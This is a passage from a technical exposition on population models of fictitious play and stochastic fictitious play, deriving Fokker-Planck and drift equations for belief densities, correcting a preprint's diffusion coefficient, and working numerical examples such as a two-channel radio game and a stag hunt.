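1. Average over the opponent's action, giving action *j* the weight $\bar b_j$.
2. Multiply by 2/*N* and divide by the length of the round, 2*h*/*N*. This cancels *N* and one factor of *h*.
3. Integrate by parts to move the derivatives from *ψ* to *f*. Because the result holds for every smooth *ψ*, it gives an equation for *f* itself.

The result is

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial t}+\operatorname{div}\big((\bar b(t)-\mu x)\,f\big)=\frac{h}{2}\sum_{k,l}\frac{\partial^2}{\partial x_k\,\partial x_l}\big(d_{kl}\,f\big)$$

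where div is the sum of the derivatives of each component along its own coordinate, and the numbers $d_{kl}$ are the entries of the diffusion matrix

$$D=\sum_i \bar b_i(t)\,(\mu x-e_i)\otimes(\mu x-e_i)$$

The symbol ⊗ denotes the table of all products of the entries of one vector with those of the other.

Perepelitsa's preprint has *h* in front of the diffusion term instead of *h*/2. The half comes from the second-order term of the Taylor series, and nothing later in the derivation cancels it. To check this directly, suppose 60 percent of the population plays L, *h* = 0.01 and memory is perfect. In one unit of time, a player sees L about 60 times, and because matches come at random, the variance of this number is also about 60. Each sighting adds 0.01 to the L entry, so the entry's variance is 60 × 0.0001 = 0.006 and its typical deviation is 0.077. The equation with *h*/2 gives the same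 figures, while *h* would give a variance of 0.012 and a typical deviation of 0.110.

*Evolutionary game theory in mixed strategies* (Pinasco, Rodriguez-Cartabia and Saintier, 2020) and *On a PDE model for Learning in Stochastic Market Entry Games* (Bou Dagher, Perepelitsa and Zatorska, 2026) both keep the factor of one half in their derivations for related learning rules. The error does little harm in the 2019 preprint, whose main conclusions rest on the drift equation, but it would matter to anyone who used the diffusion term to predict how widely records spread.

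The preprint also calls *D* positive definite, which would mean that records spread in every direction, but this is false when there is an action that nobody plays. With *n* actions, *D* is then a sum of at most *n* − 1 products, so it is singular and records don't spread in at least one direction. For instance, when everyone plays L and memory is perfect, the L entries spread because some players have more matches than others, but no R entry changes.

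With a positive memory factor, *D* is also singular wherever a record's total equals 1/*μ*, even if players use every action. Such a total stays constant, since forgetting removes *h* and the new observation adds it back. All totals approach 1/*μ*, so this is the usual state of a population that has been learning for a while. *D* is therefore only positive semi-definite, and the diffusion term never narrows the density but needn't widen it in every direction.

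### What the terms do

The drift of a record $x$ is $\bar b(t)-\mu x$. The first term is the vector of population shares, which is the same for every player, and the second is the effect of forgetting. If 60 percent of the population plays L and *μ* = 1, the record (0.2, 0.8) has drift (0.4, −0.4), so its owner is learning that L is more common than it is in the record.

The diffusion term represents luck both in whom players meet and in how often they play. Because the number of matches varies, the typical deviation is 0.077, larger than the value of about 0.05 for players who all have exactly 100 matches. Both kinds of luck accumulate with perfect memory, but forgetting limits them when *μ* = 1. If the population stays evenly split and *h* = 0.01, the L entries typically end up 0.035 away from one half, or 0.050 with the preprint's coefficient.

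The equation is nonlinear because $\bar b$ is an average over *f*. One therefore can't split the players into two halves, calculate each half's density separately and add the results, as one could with the walkers. Suppose memory is perfect, and half the operators choose L based on their records while the other half choose R. On its own, the first half would see only L and have drift (1, 0), and the second would see only R and have drift (0, 1). When they mix, everyone's drift is (0.5, 0.5).

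### Which limit comes first

The derivation needs a large *N* and a small *h*, and it uses the large *N* first. The closure comes in at a fixed step size, where it can become exact only as the population grows. For an infinite population, it leaves

$$\frac{d}{dt}\int\psi f\,dx=\frac1h\iint\Big[\psi\big(x+h(b(y)-\mu x)\big)-\psi(x)\Big]\,f(x,t)\,f(y,t)\,dx\,dy$$

in which records still move in jumps. The Taylor expansion comes afterwards.

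Pinasco and colleagues study players who hold mixed strategies in a zero-sum game. After each match, both players shift a little probability from the losing action to the winning one. They first assume an infinite population and prove that the resulting equation, in which strategies move in jumps, has a unique solution. They then shrink the steps, speed up time to compensate, and prove that solutions approach a solution of a drift equation. The randomness of play disappears in this limit, and diffusion survives only if players also make separate random errors whose variance shrinks no faster than the step size.

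The same goes for fictitious play, so the full Fokker-Planck equation refines the drift equation for small but nonzero *h*.

One can instead keep *N* fixed and let *h* go to zero first. In the companion paper, Perepelitsa contrasts the density method with this older approach, called stochastic approximation, which gives an ordinary differential equation for every entry of every player's record. For fictitious play, each record moves at a rate equal to the average best response of the *other* players, minus *μx*. This approach doesn't need independence, because with tiny steps each player meets everyone else many times before any record changes noticeably. But 1,000 operators require 2,000 linked equations. If *N* then grows, the density of these records again follows the drift equation, at least over a fixed time and as long as few players are close to a tie. The order of the limits therefore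 makes little difference to the drift equation.

Dependence between players matters more for the diffusion term, which is of order *h*. The Taylor expansion leaves out terms of order *h*², and treating rounds as continuous time leaves out terms of order *h*/*N*. Both are smaller than the diffusion term when *h* is small and *N* is large. But the closure can introduce errors of order 1/*N*, as in the example with 499 similar partners. With 1,000 players, 1/*N* is a tenth of *h* when *h* = 0.01 and equal to *h* when *h* = 0.001. In the second case, including diffusion while ignoring dependence between players may not improve the approximation.

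Perepelitsa warns that the Fokker-Planck equation and the original random process do not in general have the same long-time behaviour. For a given *N* and *h*, an approximation that is good up to time 20 may be poor at time 20,000.

### Steps without a proof

The independence closure is the largest gap. Perepelitsa (2020), in *A model of cultural evolution in the context of strategic conflict*, repeats the derivation more briefly and calls the closure only "partially justified" by a large population and private information. Bou Dagher and colleagues say they don't prove propagation of chaos for their learning process. A proof would have to show that as *N* grows, the actual distribution of players over records converges to the solution of the one-player equation. Mathematicians have proved such results for gases. *Quantitative uniform propagation of chaos for Maxwell molecules* (2015) gives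 explicit error rates that hold at all times, and *Kac's Program in Kinetic Theory* (2011) also connects the long-run behaviour of a many-particle gas to that of its limiting equation. Perepelitsa offers no comparable theorem for fictitious play.

The Taylor expansion works even though best responses jump, because it expands *ψ*, which is smooth, and does not differentiate *b*(*y*). The jumps do cause problems in the mean best response. In Hopkins's version, the share of players choosing an action changes at a rate that depends on payoff differences and on the density of players at the point of indifference. If a group of players with the same record reaches that point together, the share jumps. Perepelitsa's 2020 paper gives an example with three groups, each made up of players with the same record, in which population shares change abruptly whenever a group crosses from one best response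 to another.

Hopkins avoids such lumps by adding a small random shock to everyone's beliefs once, which spreads them out. Perepelitsa (2019) assumes that hardly anyone is exactly at a tie, which is reasonable for a smooth initial density under perfect memory. But with a positive memory factor and no diffusion, the density contracts towards a point, and if that point is a mixed equilibrium, nearly everyone ends up close to a tie.

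The preprint also assumes without proof that the drift equation has a unique, regular solution. The 2020 paper proves part of this. In its model, players also reproduce in proportion to their success and pass their records to their children, and setting reproduction to zero gives fictitious play with perfect memory. Perepelitsa proves that a unique solution exists, in a sense that allows for kinks and jumps, if the initial density is smooth and vanishes outside a bounded region. The proof relies on all records moving by the same amount, so that the path of the population shares determines where the density goes. It doesn't cover a positive memory factor or the diffusion term.

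### Deriving the equation for another observation rule

The same method works for other rules, but the diffusion term is easy to get wrong. The following steps are a checklist:

1. Write the change in a player's record at one update as *h* times a vector *v*, which depends on the record and on what the player sees.
2. Set the clock so that each player makes 1/*h* updates per unit of time. The average of *v* is then the drift.
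3. Find the diffusion matrix, which goes with the factor *h*/2. If updates come at random times, it is the average of *v* ⊗ *v*. If everyone updates on a fixed schedule, subtract the product of the average of *v* with itself, which leaves the covariance matrix. A fixed schedule can also add a correction of order *h* to the drift.
4. List the players whose records affect *v* and write down the joint density this requires. One opponent requires a density for two players, and *k* opponents require one for *k* + 1. The closure has to replace the whole joint density with a product. Bou Dagher and colleagues need independence among three players, because their diffusion term contains the square of a head count.
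5. Check whether different players' updates share the same random part, as when everyone watches the same match. The one-player equation then misleadingly shows the density spreading out, because averaging over everyone else removes the terms that describe players moving together.
6. Hold the population shares fixed and calculate the mean and variance of one player's record directly. If the equation gives a different answer, look for a missing half or a wrong clock.

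The table applies these steps to four rules. The last column is for perfect memory, *h* = 0.01 and 60 percent on L. The matrix diag($\bar b$) is diagonal, with the population shares as its entries.

| What a player sees | Diffusion matrix | Typical deviation of the L entry after one unit of time |
|---|---|---|
| One opponent, at random times | $\sum_i \bar b_i(\mu x-e_i)\otimes(\mu x-e_i)$ | 0.077 |
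| One opponent in every round | $\operatorname{diag}(\bar b)-\bar b\otimes\bar b$ | 0.049 |
| The average of five opponents in every round | $\tfrac15\big(\operatorname{diag}(\bar b)-\bar b\otimes\bar b\big)$ | 0.022 |
| Every other player in every round | 0 | 0 |

The drift is the same in all four cases. The last row corresponds to a round-robin tournament, one of the matching schemes Hopkins lists, in which each player meets every opponent exactly once per round, so Hopkins's distribution of beliefs shifts without changing its shape. *The Evolutionary Dynamics of Independent Learning Agents in Population Games* (2020) derives the same kind of equation for a broader class of learners. In its model, an agent's state and the population's state fully determine the agent's next update, so the equation has drift but no diffusion.

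## Solving the equation: a two-action example with numbers

With perfect memory, the density of records moves under the drift equation without changing shape, so solving the equation only requires finding where the density goes.

### A box of records

Perepelitsa starts with records spread evenly over the box [0, 1] × [3, 4]. Each operator's L entry is between 0 and 1 and its R entry is between 3 and 4, so everyone expects R and plays L. Let *d* be the R coordinate of the box's centre minus the L coordinate. It starts at 3 and falls at rate 1 while everyone plays L, because the L entries grow at rate 1 and the R entries don't change. At *t* = 2 the box has reached [2, 3] × [3, 4], and its corner (3, 3) touches the diagonal, where the two entries are equal and an operator is indifferent.

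After that, part of the box lies beyond the diagonal, and the operators there play R. That part is a right-angled triangle with two sides of length 1 − *d*, so the share on L is

$$p = 1-\tfrac12(1-d)^2$$

The gap falls at a rate equal to the share on L minus the share on R, which is 2*p* − 1. Therefore

$$d' = -d(2-d),\qquad d=\frac{2}{1+e^{2(t-2)}}$$

The rest of the table follows from *d*. The average payoff is 2*p*(1 − *p*), the chance that two randomly chosen operators are on different channels.

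| Time | Gap *d* | Share on L | Mean belief that the other plays L | Average payoff per match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 1 | 0.121 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.299 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.416 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.238 | 0.710 | 0.483 | 0.412 |
| 4 | 0.036 | 0.535 | 0.498 | 0.498 |
| 5 | 0.005 | 0.505 | 0.500 | 0.500 |

So the average payoff tends to one half, whereas the two synchronised operators earn zero forever. With *h* = 0.001, a player has about 1,000 matches per unit of time, and each operator ends up losing about 1,333 points while learning, compared with someone who earned one half per match from the start. Three quarters of that loss comes before anyone has tried R.

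The population escapes the collisions because its members have different records, so they cross the diagonal one after another and not all at once. Hopkins's formula for how fast the share changes, the payoff difference times the density of players at indifference, gives the same result. The density of gaps at zero is 1 − *d*, and R pays 2*p* − 1 more than L, so

$$p' = -(1-d)(2p-1)$$

Perepelitsa's equation is similar but uses √2(1 − *d*), the length of the diagonal inside the box, where it should use 1 − *d*. The extra factor of √2 makes the share move about 41 percent too fast but doesn't change where it ends up.

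Hopkins also shows that with two actions, the spread of beliefs can change how fast the share moves but not its direction. If the box has sides of length *a*, the gap closes at a rate of about 2/*a* near the equilibrium, so it closes faster when players' records are more similar. In one of Hopkins's discrete-time examples, the population reaches the equilibrium split, half and half, in one round. All players start by preferring their first action, by amounts spread evenly between 0 and 1. The first round of collisions reduces every preference by 0.5, so exactly half the players switch.

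If all the operators start with the same record, say (0.5, 3.5), the drift equation breaks down, because everyone would reach the diagonal at once. In Perepelitsa's matching scheme, however, some operators have more matches than others, and this alone separates them. With *h* = 0.001, the gaps typically differ from their average by about 0.055 when they reach the diagonal around *t* = 3. The share on L then falls from 98 to 54 percent in roughly 0.2 units of time, compared with 1.8 for the box, but the population doesn't get stuck in a cycle of collisions.

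### Who plays what in the end

By *t* = 5 the box is centred on the diagonal and moving along it, with both entries growing at rate 1/2. According to the drift equation, an operator on one side of the diagonal now stays on that side. Half the operators therefore play L in every match and the other half play R, so the population as a whole matches the mixed equilibrium although no individual mixes.

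By *t* = 20 the operators' beliefs hardly differ. The average record then totals 24, so a gap of 1 puts a belief only about 0.02 away from one half. Everyone is nearly indifferent, but a player using exact best responses acts on even the smallest preference. Perepelitsa's companion paper has a related result for players who learn from rewards, in which the population's average behaviour reaches the mixed equilibrium but the individual probabilities in general do not.

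Diffusion blurs this division of labour because chance moves operators near the diagonal from one side to the other. In finite populations, a small effect helps preserve it. Fudenberg and Takahashi point out that players never meet themselves, so when the population is evenly split, an operator on L meets R players slightly more than half the time and has a reason to stay on L. They show that in a large enough population this effect does not keep beliefs apart if responses are smooth. The argument fails with exact best responses, because a tiny difference in beliefs can completely change a player's action.

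### Checking the box against simulated players

Perepelitsa compared the predicted box with the records from one simulated run of 1,000 players, using *h* = 0.001, and describes the agreement as good. The coordinates of the centre always add up to 4 + *t*, so at *t* = 20 the centre should be at (12, 12). Perepelitsa's numerical solution gives (12.001, 12.001).

The length of the simulation is less clear. The text gives the number of matches as 1000/*h*, which is one million, and the figure's caption gives 40,000. But a match takes 2*h*/*N* units of time, so reaching *t* = 20 takes ten million matches, or 20,000 per player. Counting from the records gives the same total, since each match adds 0.001 to two of the 1,000 records and each record has to grow by 20.

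If the stated *N* and *h* are right, the figure must show about ten million matches. With those values, the box would have moved by 0.08 after 40,000 matches and would only just have touched the diagonal after a million. A run of 40,000 matches could reach *t* = 20 if *h* were 0.25, but random variation would then spread the L entries by about 1.7, more than the width of the box.

The drift equation predicts a box with sharp edges, which the diffusion term blurs. With perfect memory, the variance that luck adds to an entry is *h* times the entry's growth. By *t* = 20 the L entries have grown by 11.5 and the R entries by 8.5, so the standard deviations due to luck are 0.107 and 0.092, and the edges should be blurred by about 0.1.

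Counting the points outside the predicted box would show which coefficient is right, and is a sharper test than looking at the picture. With these deviations, about 15 percent of the players should be outside the box, or roughly 150 of the 1,000. Perepelitsa's doubled coefficient would put about 21 percent outside.

### Other two-action games

The result for the radio game extends to any symmetric two-action game in which each action is the best response to the other. Let *A* be how much more R earns than L against an L player, and *B* how much more L earns than R against an R player, with both positive. The mixed equilibrium has a share

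$$p^*=\frac{B}{A+B}$$

on L. Perepelitsa's Theorem 1 covers perfect memory and the drift equation. It requires a smooth initial density that vanishes outside a bounded region in the interior of the positive quadrant. The mean belief and the population shares then both converge to the mixed equilibrium.

The theorem doesn't strictly cover the box, because the box has sharp edges and touches the line where the L entry is zero. Perepelitsa's supporting argument also assumes that the line of indifference always crosses the density along a stretch longer than some fixed minimum. This assumption fails if the population forms two separate clusters of equal size and the line comes to rest between them.

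A short calculation avoids these restrictions. For a record with entries $x_L$ and $x_R$, define

$$y=x_L-p^*(x_L+x_R)$$

A player chooses L when *y* is negative and R when it is positive. The L entry grows at rate *p*, the share of players choosing L, and the total grows at rate 1, so every *y* changes at rate *p* − *p*\*. When more than a share *p*\* of players choose L, every *y* rises and some players switch to R. The reverse happens when fewer do. The share choosing L therefore tends to *p*\*, as long as no positive fraction of players has exactly the same *y*. A player's belief in L is *p*\* + *y*/total, and since the total keeps growing while *y* converges, all beliefs also tend to *p*\*.

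Suppose playing L against R earns 2 and the other payoffs in the radio game stay the same. Then *A* = 1 and *B* = 2, and the box stops moving relative to the line of indifference when two thirds of its area is on the L side.

Ramsza and Seymour had already used their first-order equation to show convergence to Nash equilibrium in two-action coordination games and anti-coordination games like this one. For anti-coordination games, they also found that their diffusion equation leads to the same long-run shares.

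### When old observations fade

A positive memory factor shrinks the difference between any two records at rate *μ*. The box stays square, but its sides have length *e*^(−*μt*).

There is no need to solve the equation again. A best response depends only on the proportions in a record, so multiplying all the records by *e*^(*μt*) changes nobody's action. The rescaled records obey the perfect-memory equation, with time measured on the clock

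$$T=\frac{e^{\mu t}-1}{\mu}$$

With *μ* = 1, this clock reaches 2 when *t* is 1.10, 3 when *t* is 1.39, and 4 when *t* is 1.61. The shares on L at those times are 1, 0.71 and 0.54, as in the table. The population goes through the same sequence of shares and beliefs as before, only faster, because the operators discard their early evidence for R. *Learning in Games with Unstable Equilibria* (Benaïm, Hofbauer and Hopkins, 2009) describes the same difference in discrete time, where the step size of beliefs is 1/(*t* + 1) with perfect memory and constant with fading memory.

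If the drift equation were the whole story, the box would shrink to a point at which everyone is indifferent. Luck in matching prevents that. Once a record's total has settled at 1/*μ*, each match multiplies the player's belief in L by 1 − *μh*, then adds *μh* if the opponent plays L. When forgetting and new luck balance, the variance of beliefs is

$$\frac{(\mu h)^2\,p(1-p)}{1-(1-\mu h)^2}\;\approx\;\frac{\mu h}{2}\,p(1-p)$$

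With *μh* = 0.01 and *p* = 1/2, this gives the typical deviation of 0.035 mentioned earlier. The variance is of order *h*, so the deviations around the equilibrium are of order √*h*, not of order *h* as Perepelitsa describes them. Making *h* a hundred times smaller therefore makes the deviations only ten times smaller.

With fading memory, operators also no longer stay on one channel permanently. One match moves a belief near one half by 0.005, and beliefs cluster tightly enough around one half that about 5.6 percent of them cross it in each match. An operator therefore changes channel about once every 18 matches on average, though the changes come in bursts. Half the operators are still on L, and the average payoff is still 1/2.

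### Best-response dynamics as a special case

Economists often describe learning in a large population with a much simpler equation, best-response dynamics, which tracks a single average instead of a density. The drift equation reduces to it when all beliefs are nearly the same.

Take one player with record *x*, total *S* and belief *λ* = *x*/*S*. The record grows at rate $\bar b-\mu x$ and the total at rate 1 − *μS*. Differentiating the quotient gives

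$$\frac{d\lambda}{dt}=\frac{\bar b-\lambda}{S}$$

The memory factor cancels, because forgetting removes the same proportion of every entry. Averaging over players gives Perepelitsa's equation for the mean belief Λ. Now suppose everyone has nearly the same record. All the totals are then nearly equal, and except close to a tie, everyone has the same best response *b*(Λ), so

$$\frac{d\Lambda}{dt}=\frac{b(\Lambda)-\Lambda}{S(t)}$$

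The total *S* affects only how fast Λ changes. Rescaling time to remove *S* gives Λ′ = *b*(Λ) − Λ, the form Gilboa and Matsui (1991) used in *Social Stability and Equilibrium*.

Both kinds of memory eventually bring beliefs together. Fading memory shrinks the box, while with perfect memory the totals outgrow the differences between players. But players with nearly the same belief can still choose different actions.

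Suppose every operator has the record at the centre of the original box, (0.5, 3.5). Under best-response dynamics, everyone then plays L until *t* = 3, when the common belief reaches exactly one half and the population splits evenly. For the population spread over the box, the mean belief at *t* = 3 is 0.483, so best-response dynamics is off by less than 0.02. It approximates actions and payoffs poorly near a tie. Just before *t* = 3, it puts the whole population on L with an average payoff of zero, when the actual share is 0.71 and the actual payoff is 0.41.

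Gilboa and Matsui's equation also describes a different quantity, the shares of people taking each action. As in Ely and Sandholm's model, only a small fraction of people switch to a best response in any short interval. If 12.5 percent of the operators are on L, that share rises smoothly towards one half, and the average payoff starts at about 0.22. In fictitious play, if the population *believes* L has a probability of 12.5 percent, everyone plays L and earns nothing. Gilboa and Matsui say that their solution concept differs from fictitious play.

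A player who is indifferent between actions has many best responses, so *b*(Λ) is a set and the equation becomes a differential inclusion, which allows movement toward any member of the set. *Evolutionary Dynamics May Eliminate All Strategies Used in Correlated Equilibria* (2009) counts as a solution any absolutely continuous path that satisfies the inclusion at almost every time. Several such paths can start from the same point.

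In a coordination game, operators earn 1 for being on the *same* channel. If the common belief is exactly one half, the population may stay there forever under best-response dynamics, or it may leave at any moment in either direction. With a box of records centred on the diagonal, the drift equation has only one solution, in which the population stays evenly split. If the centre starts a distance *D* = 0.01 off the diagonal, *D* grows according to *D*′ = *D*(2 − *D*) and takes 2.65 units of time to reach 1, when everyone is on the same channel. Best-response dynamics puts everyone on the same channel immediately. The even split is unstable under both dynamics, as Gilboa and Matsui argue for a similar game, but best-response dynamics leaves out the long period of mixed behaviour.

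### When there is no formula

The box is easy because its shape never matters beyond one triangle. With more actions or an irregular initial density, one usually has to compute the solution. Hu and colleagues call equations of this kind notoriously difficult to solve and turn to the mean and variance of beliefs. Another option is to represent the density by a large number of sample records and move them in small steps of time Δ*t*:

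1. Choose *M* records that represent the initial density. For a box, space them evenly.
2. Find the fraction of records for which each action is the best response. These fractions form $\bar b$.
3. Move each record *x* by $\Delta t\,(\bar b-\mu x)$. To include diffusion, add a random kick with mean zero and covariance matrix *hD*Δ*t*, where *D* is the diffusion matrix.
4. Repeat until the end time. Then run the whole calculation again with half the time step and twice as many records, and see whether the answer changes.

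The box is a useful first test of this because the answer there is known. With Δ*t* = 0.1 and enough records, the computed share on L at *t* = 3 is 0.695 instead of 0.710, and halving the time step roughly halves the error. Choosing the records at random adds a sampling error of about 0.014 in that share when *M* is 1,000.

A more serious error appears if the time step is too long for the width of the density. When the box has sides of length *a*, the gap closes at a rate of about 2/*a*. The calculation overshoots the diagonal if Δ*t* is more than about *a*/2, and each overshoot is bigger than the last if Δ*t* is more than about *a*. With fading memory and no diffusion, the box keeps shrinking, so any fixed time step eventually becomes too long. For *μ* = 1 and Δ*t* = 0.01, this happens at about *t* = 4.6. The whole population then starts jumping back and forth across the diagonal, just like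 the two operators who collide forever, but here the time step is the cause. Including diffusion with *h* = 0.01 prevents this by keeping the records far enough apart for the same time step to work.

One can also keep a fixed lattice of points and move the population's mass between them. *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (2026) uses this method for a population whose members adjust their strategies in repeated games. When mass lands between lattice points, bilinear interpolation divides it among the surrounding points, with nearer points getting more.

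The lattice avoids sampling error but introduces false diffusion. Suppose the points are 0.05 apart and Δ*t* = 0.01. While everyone plays L, the L entries should grow by 0.01 per step. Interpolation instead leaves four fifths of the mass where it is and moves one fifth by the full 0.05. This gives the right average movement but spreads the mass out. By *t* = 2, it has added a typical deviation of 0.28 to the L entries, compared with 0.045 from the real diffusion when *h* = 0.001. Shorter time steps make it slightly worse. To get the false diffusion below the real one with short time steps, the spacing has to be smaller than *h*, which for records between 0 and 13 means about 170 million lattice points. Sample records don't have this problem, so they are the better choice when the diffusion term matters.

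## Smoothed choices and differing beliefs in several groups

Exact best responses jump at the point of indifference, which keeps the two colliding operators synchronized and makes numerical solutions overshoot. Stochastic fictitious play removes this jump by letting choices change gradually with beliefs.

### Random payoffs and the logit rule

In the 1993 published version of their paper, Fudenberg and Kreps add a small random shock to each of a player's payoffs in every round. Only the player sees the shocks, and chooses whichever action is worth more after them, which is usually but not always the one with the higher expected payoff. The choice looks random to everyone else, with probabilities that depend smoothly on the player's belief.

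The distribution of the shocks determines the choice rule. Independent shocks from a Gumbel distribution (a lopsided bell curve) produce exactly the logit rule, and smaller shocks correspond to a larger *β*. The logit rule also has a second interpretation. If *u* lists the expected payoffs of the actions, a logit player behaves like someone who chooses the mixed strategy *x* that maximises

$$\pi(x)=\sum_s x_s u_s-\frac1\beta\sum_s x_s\ln x_s$$

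The second term is largest when the player mixes evenly, so it works as a bonus for randomness.

In a quantal response equilibrium, everyone's smoothed best response to their beliefs matches those beliefs. In the version of the radio game where playing L against R earns 2, two thirds of the population play L in the mixed Nash equilibrium. In the quantal response equilibrium, the share *p* playing L solves *p* = 1/(1 + *e*^(−*β*(2 − 3*p*))), which gives 0.647 for *β* = 10 and 0.571 for *β* = 1. The share approaches two thirds as *β* grows.

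Smoothing also helps the two operators who always play each other. Choosing L and R with equal probability is still an equilibrium for them, but when *β* is 10, a shift of 0.01 in one operator's belief shifts that operator's play by 0.05 in the opposite direction. Small differences between the two therefore grow until one is nearly always on L and the other nearly always on R. Fudenberg and Takahashi describe the same outcome for a similar game. According to *A survey of random processes with reinforcement*, Fudenberg and Kreps proved that stochastic fictitious play converges in two-by-two games with only one Nash equilibrium.

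### Why shared observations bring beliefs together

Hu and colleagues use the logit rule in their network of groups, where players observe the average play of each neighbouring group. All players start with records of the same total weight *λ* about every neighbour. If $\bar x_i$ is the average play of group *i* and *q* is a player's belief about that group, one round changes the belief by

$$q(t+1)-q(t)=\frac{\bar x_i(t)-q(t)}{\lambda+t+1}$$

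Let $p_i(q,t)$ be the density of beliefs about group *i*. In continuous time it obeys a drift equation,

$$\frac{\partial p_i}{\partial t}+\operatorname{div}\left(\frac{\bar x_i-q}{\lambda+t+1}\,p_i\right)=0$$

which Hu and colleagues derive by the same kind of small-step expansion as Perepelitsa's. Here $\bar x_i$ is an average of logit responses over the beliefs that group *i* holds about its own neighbours.

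The spread of beliefs follows a simple law. Consider two players who watch group *i* and whose beliefs about it differ by *D*. Both see the same $\bar x_i$, so it cancels when one subtracts one player's equation from the other's:

$$\frac{dD}{dt}=-\frac{D}{\lambda+t+1},\qquad D(t)=\frac{\lambda+1}{\lambda+t+1}\,D(0)$$

Every difference shrinks by the same factor, so the variance shrinks by its square:

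$$\operatorname{Var}(t)=\left(\frac{\lambda+1}{\lambda+t+1}\right)^2\operatorname{Var}(0)$$

With *λ* = 10, differences in belief halve by round 11 and fall to a tenth by round 99. The payoffs, the network and the choice rule affect only $\bar x_i$, which has dropped out, so the law holds in every game of this kind. Differences shrink even when the groups are opponents in a zero-sum game and nobody gains from agreeing. The beliefs need not settle, since a population can agree and then cycle together.

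The law requires a common *λ*. Suppose two players both expect L with probability 0.5, but one has a record of total weight 1 and the other a record of total weight 10. If the group they watch plays L in all of the next nine rounds, the first player's belief rises to 0.95 and the second's only to 0.74, so they now disagree. The disagreement eventually fades, because after many rounds both records consist almost entirely of the same observations.

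The law does not apply to fixed pairs, because members of the same group observe different opponents. Hu and colleagues imagine two groups, with A and C in one and B and D in the other, where A only ever observes B and C only ever observes D. If they play the radio game, A may settle on L with B on R, while C settles on R with D on L. A then keeps expecting R and C keeps expecting L, even though they belong to the same group.

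### Competing groups have one resting point

A network game is weighted zero-sum if there are positive weights $\omega_i$, one for each group, such that the groups' weighted payoffs always add up to zero. For such games, Hu and colleagues prove that beliefs converge to a single quantal response equilibrium, even if the game has infinitely many Nash equilibria.

The proof starts with a population in which everyone already holds the same belief $q_i$ about each group *i*. On the clock *τ* = ln((*λ* + *t* + 1)/(*λ* + 1)), the dynamics are simply

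$$\frac{dq_i}{d\tau}=x_i-q_i$$

where $x_i$ is group *i*'s logit response. Let $\pi_i(x_i,q)$ be the group's expected payoff plus its bonus for randomness, and define

$$L=\sum_i\omega_i\big[\pi_i(x_i,q)-\pi_i(q_i,q)\big]$$

This adds up how much better each group's actual response is than the behaviour others expect of it. *L* is a Lyapunov function, meaning a quantity that keeps falling until the system comes to rest. The argument has three steps:

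1. *L* is never negative, because $x_i$ maximises $\pi_i$. It is zero only when every $x_i$ equals $q_i$, which is a quantal response equilibrium.
2. The game is zero-sum, so the expected payoffs in the second part of *L* cancel. What remains is strictly convex in the beliefs and can reach its minimum at only one point. At least one quantal response equilibrium always exists, so there is exactly one.
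3. When one differentiates *L*, the payoff terms cancel again and leave

$$\frac{dL}{d\tau}=-\frac1\beta\sum_i\omega_i\sum_s(x_{is}-q_{is})(\ln x_{is}-\ln q_{is})$$

The two brackets always have the same sign, so *L* falls until the beliefs reach the equilibrium.

For the logit rule, the right-hand side is always at most −*L*, so *L* falls at least as fast as 1/(*λ* + *t* + 1).

A group's average response differs from its response to the average belief by at most a constant times the variance of beliefs within the group. This variance tends to zero, so the equation for the mean belief approaches the equation for a population in agreement. A theorem by Horst Thieme then implies that the mean belief converges to a resting point of the limiting equation, unless several resting points form a closed chain. No such chain exists when there is a single globally stable resting point.

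Hu and colleagues illustrate the result with five groups in a line playing a version of matching pennies. Members of the three middle groups want to match the next group and mismatch the previous one. Group 1 always plays heads and group 5 always plays tails. In the Nash equilibria, groups 2 and 4 play tails, and group 3 is indifferent and may mix heads and tails in any proportion. In simulations with different starting beliefs, group 3 always ended up playing heads with probability one half. This is because groups 2 and 4 play alike, so group 3's two incentives cancel, and a logit player who is exactly indifferent chooses each option with equal probability.

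### Coordinating groups and the star condition

Hu and colleagues prove the corresponding theorem for coordination games in which the two players on each link receive the same payoff. Beliefs converge to the set of quantal response equilibria, of which there may be several. The theorem requires the network to be a star, in which one central group plays against several outer groups that don't play each other, or a collection of separate stars. Two linked groups count as a star.

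Their proof uses a function that rises over time, namely the shared payoffs at the current beliefs plus the bonuses for randomness. Hu and colleagues restrict the network "due to technical reasons", but the restriction looks unnecessary. Write $v(q_i)$ for the bonus and add up the shared payoffs over all links of an arbitrary network:

$$F=\sum_{\text{links }ij}q_i^{\top}A_{ij}q_j+\sum_i v(q_i)$$

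Here $A_{ij}$ is the payoff table on the link between groups *i* and *j*. For any network, differentiating *F* gives the same kind of expression as in the third step above, but without the weights and with a plus sign. *F* therefore keeps rising until every group's play matches the beliefs about it.

The later conference version, *The Best of Both Worlds in Network Population Games* by Hu, Soh and Piliouras, adds that almost every game between two groups with two actions each becomes either zero-sum or of this shared-payoff type when its payoffs are rescaled. Stochastic fictitious play therefore converges in almost all of these games.

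### How disagreement can select an equilibrium

Initial differences disappear in the end, but by then they may have determined which equilibrium the population reaches. Hu and colleagues show this with a stag hunt between two groups. Each player hunts stag (S) or hare (H) and earns:

| | Other plays H | Other plays S |
|---|---|---|
| Play H | 1 | 2 |
| Play S | 0 | 4 |

A player who believes that the other will play S with probability *s* expects 4*s* from S and 1 + *s* from H, so S is the better choice if *s* exceeds 1/3. Everyone is best off if all hunt stag, but hunting hare is safer. The logit response with *β* = 10 is

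$$f(s)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-10(3s-1)}}$$

Suppose the mean belief in S is 0.3 in both groups. If everyone holds exactly that belief, each player hunts stag with probability 0.27. Players then see less stag hunting than they expected, so their beliefs fall and the population ends up hunting hare.

Suppose half of each group believes 0 and the other half believes 0.6. The pessimists almost never hunt stag and the optimists almost always do, so 50 percent of players hunt stag. The mean belief rises from 0.3 towards 0.5, and the pessimists' belief rises too. According to the equation with *λ* = 10, the pessimists' belief passes one third after about 17 rounds, and from then on both halves favour stag.

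The logit curve bends upwards below 1/3, so spreading beliefs around a low mean adds more stag hunters among players with higher beliefs than it removes among those with lower beliefs. Hu and colleagues tested two smoother starting distributions with the same mean of 0.3, using *λ* = 10 and *β* = 10 for both. The population ended up hunting stag when the variance was 0.01 and hare when it was about 0.0005. By direct calculation, 37 percent hunt stag at the start with the larger variance, which is above the mean belief, and 29 percent with the smaller variance, which is below it. Simulations with 1,000 players per group, averaged over 100 runs, agreed with the numerical solution of the drift equation.

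### Testing the moment closure

To avoid solving for a whole density, Hu and colleagues also use a moment closure, which keeps the mean and variance of beliefs and ignores higher moments. For the stag hunt, expanding *f* around the mean belief *m* gives

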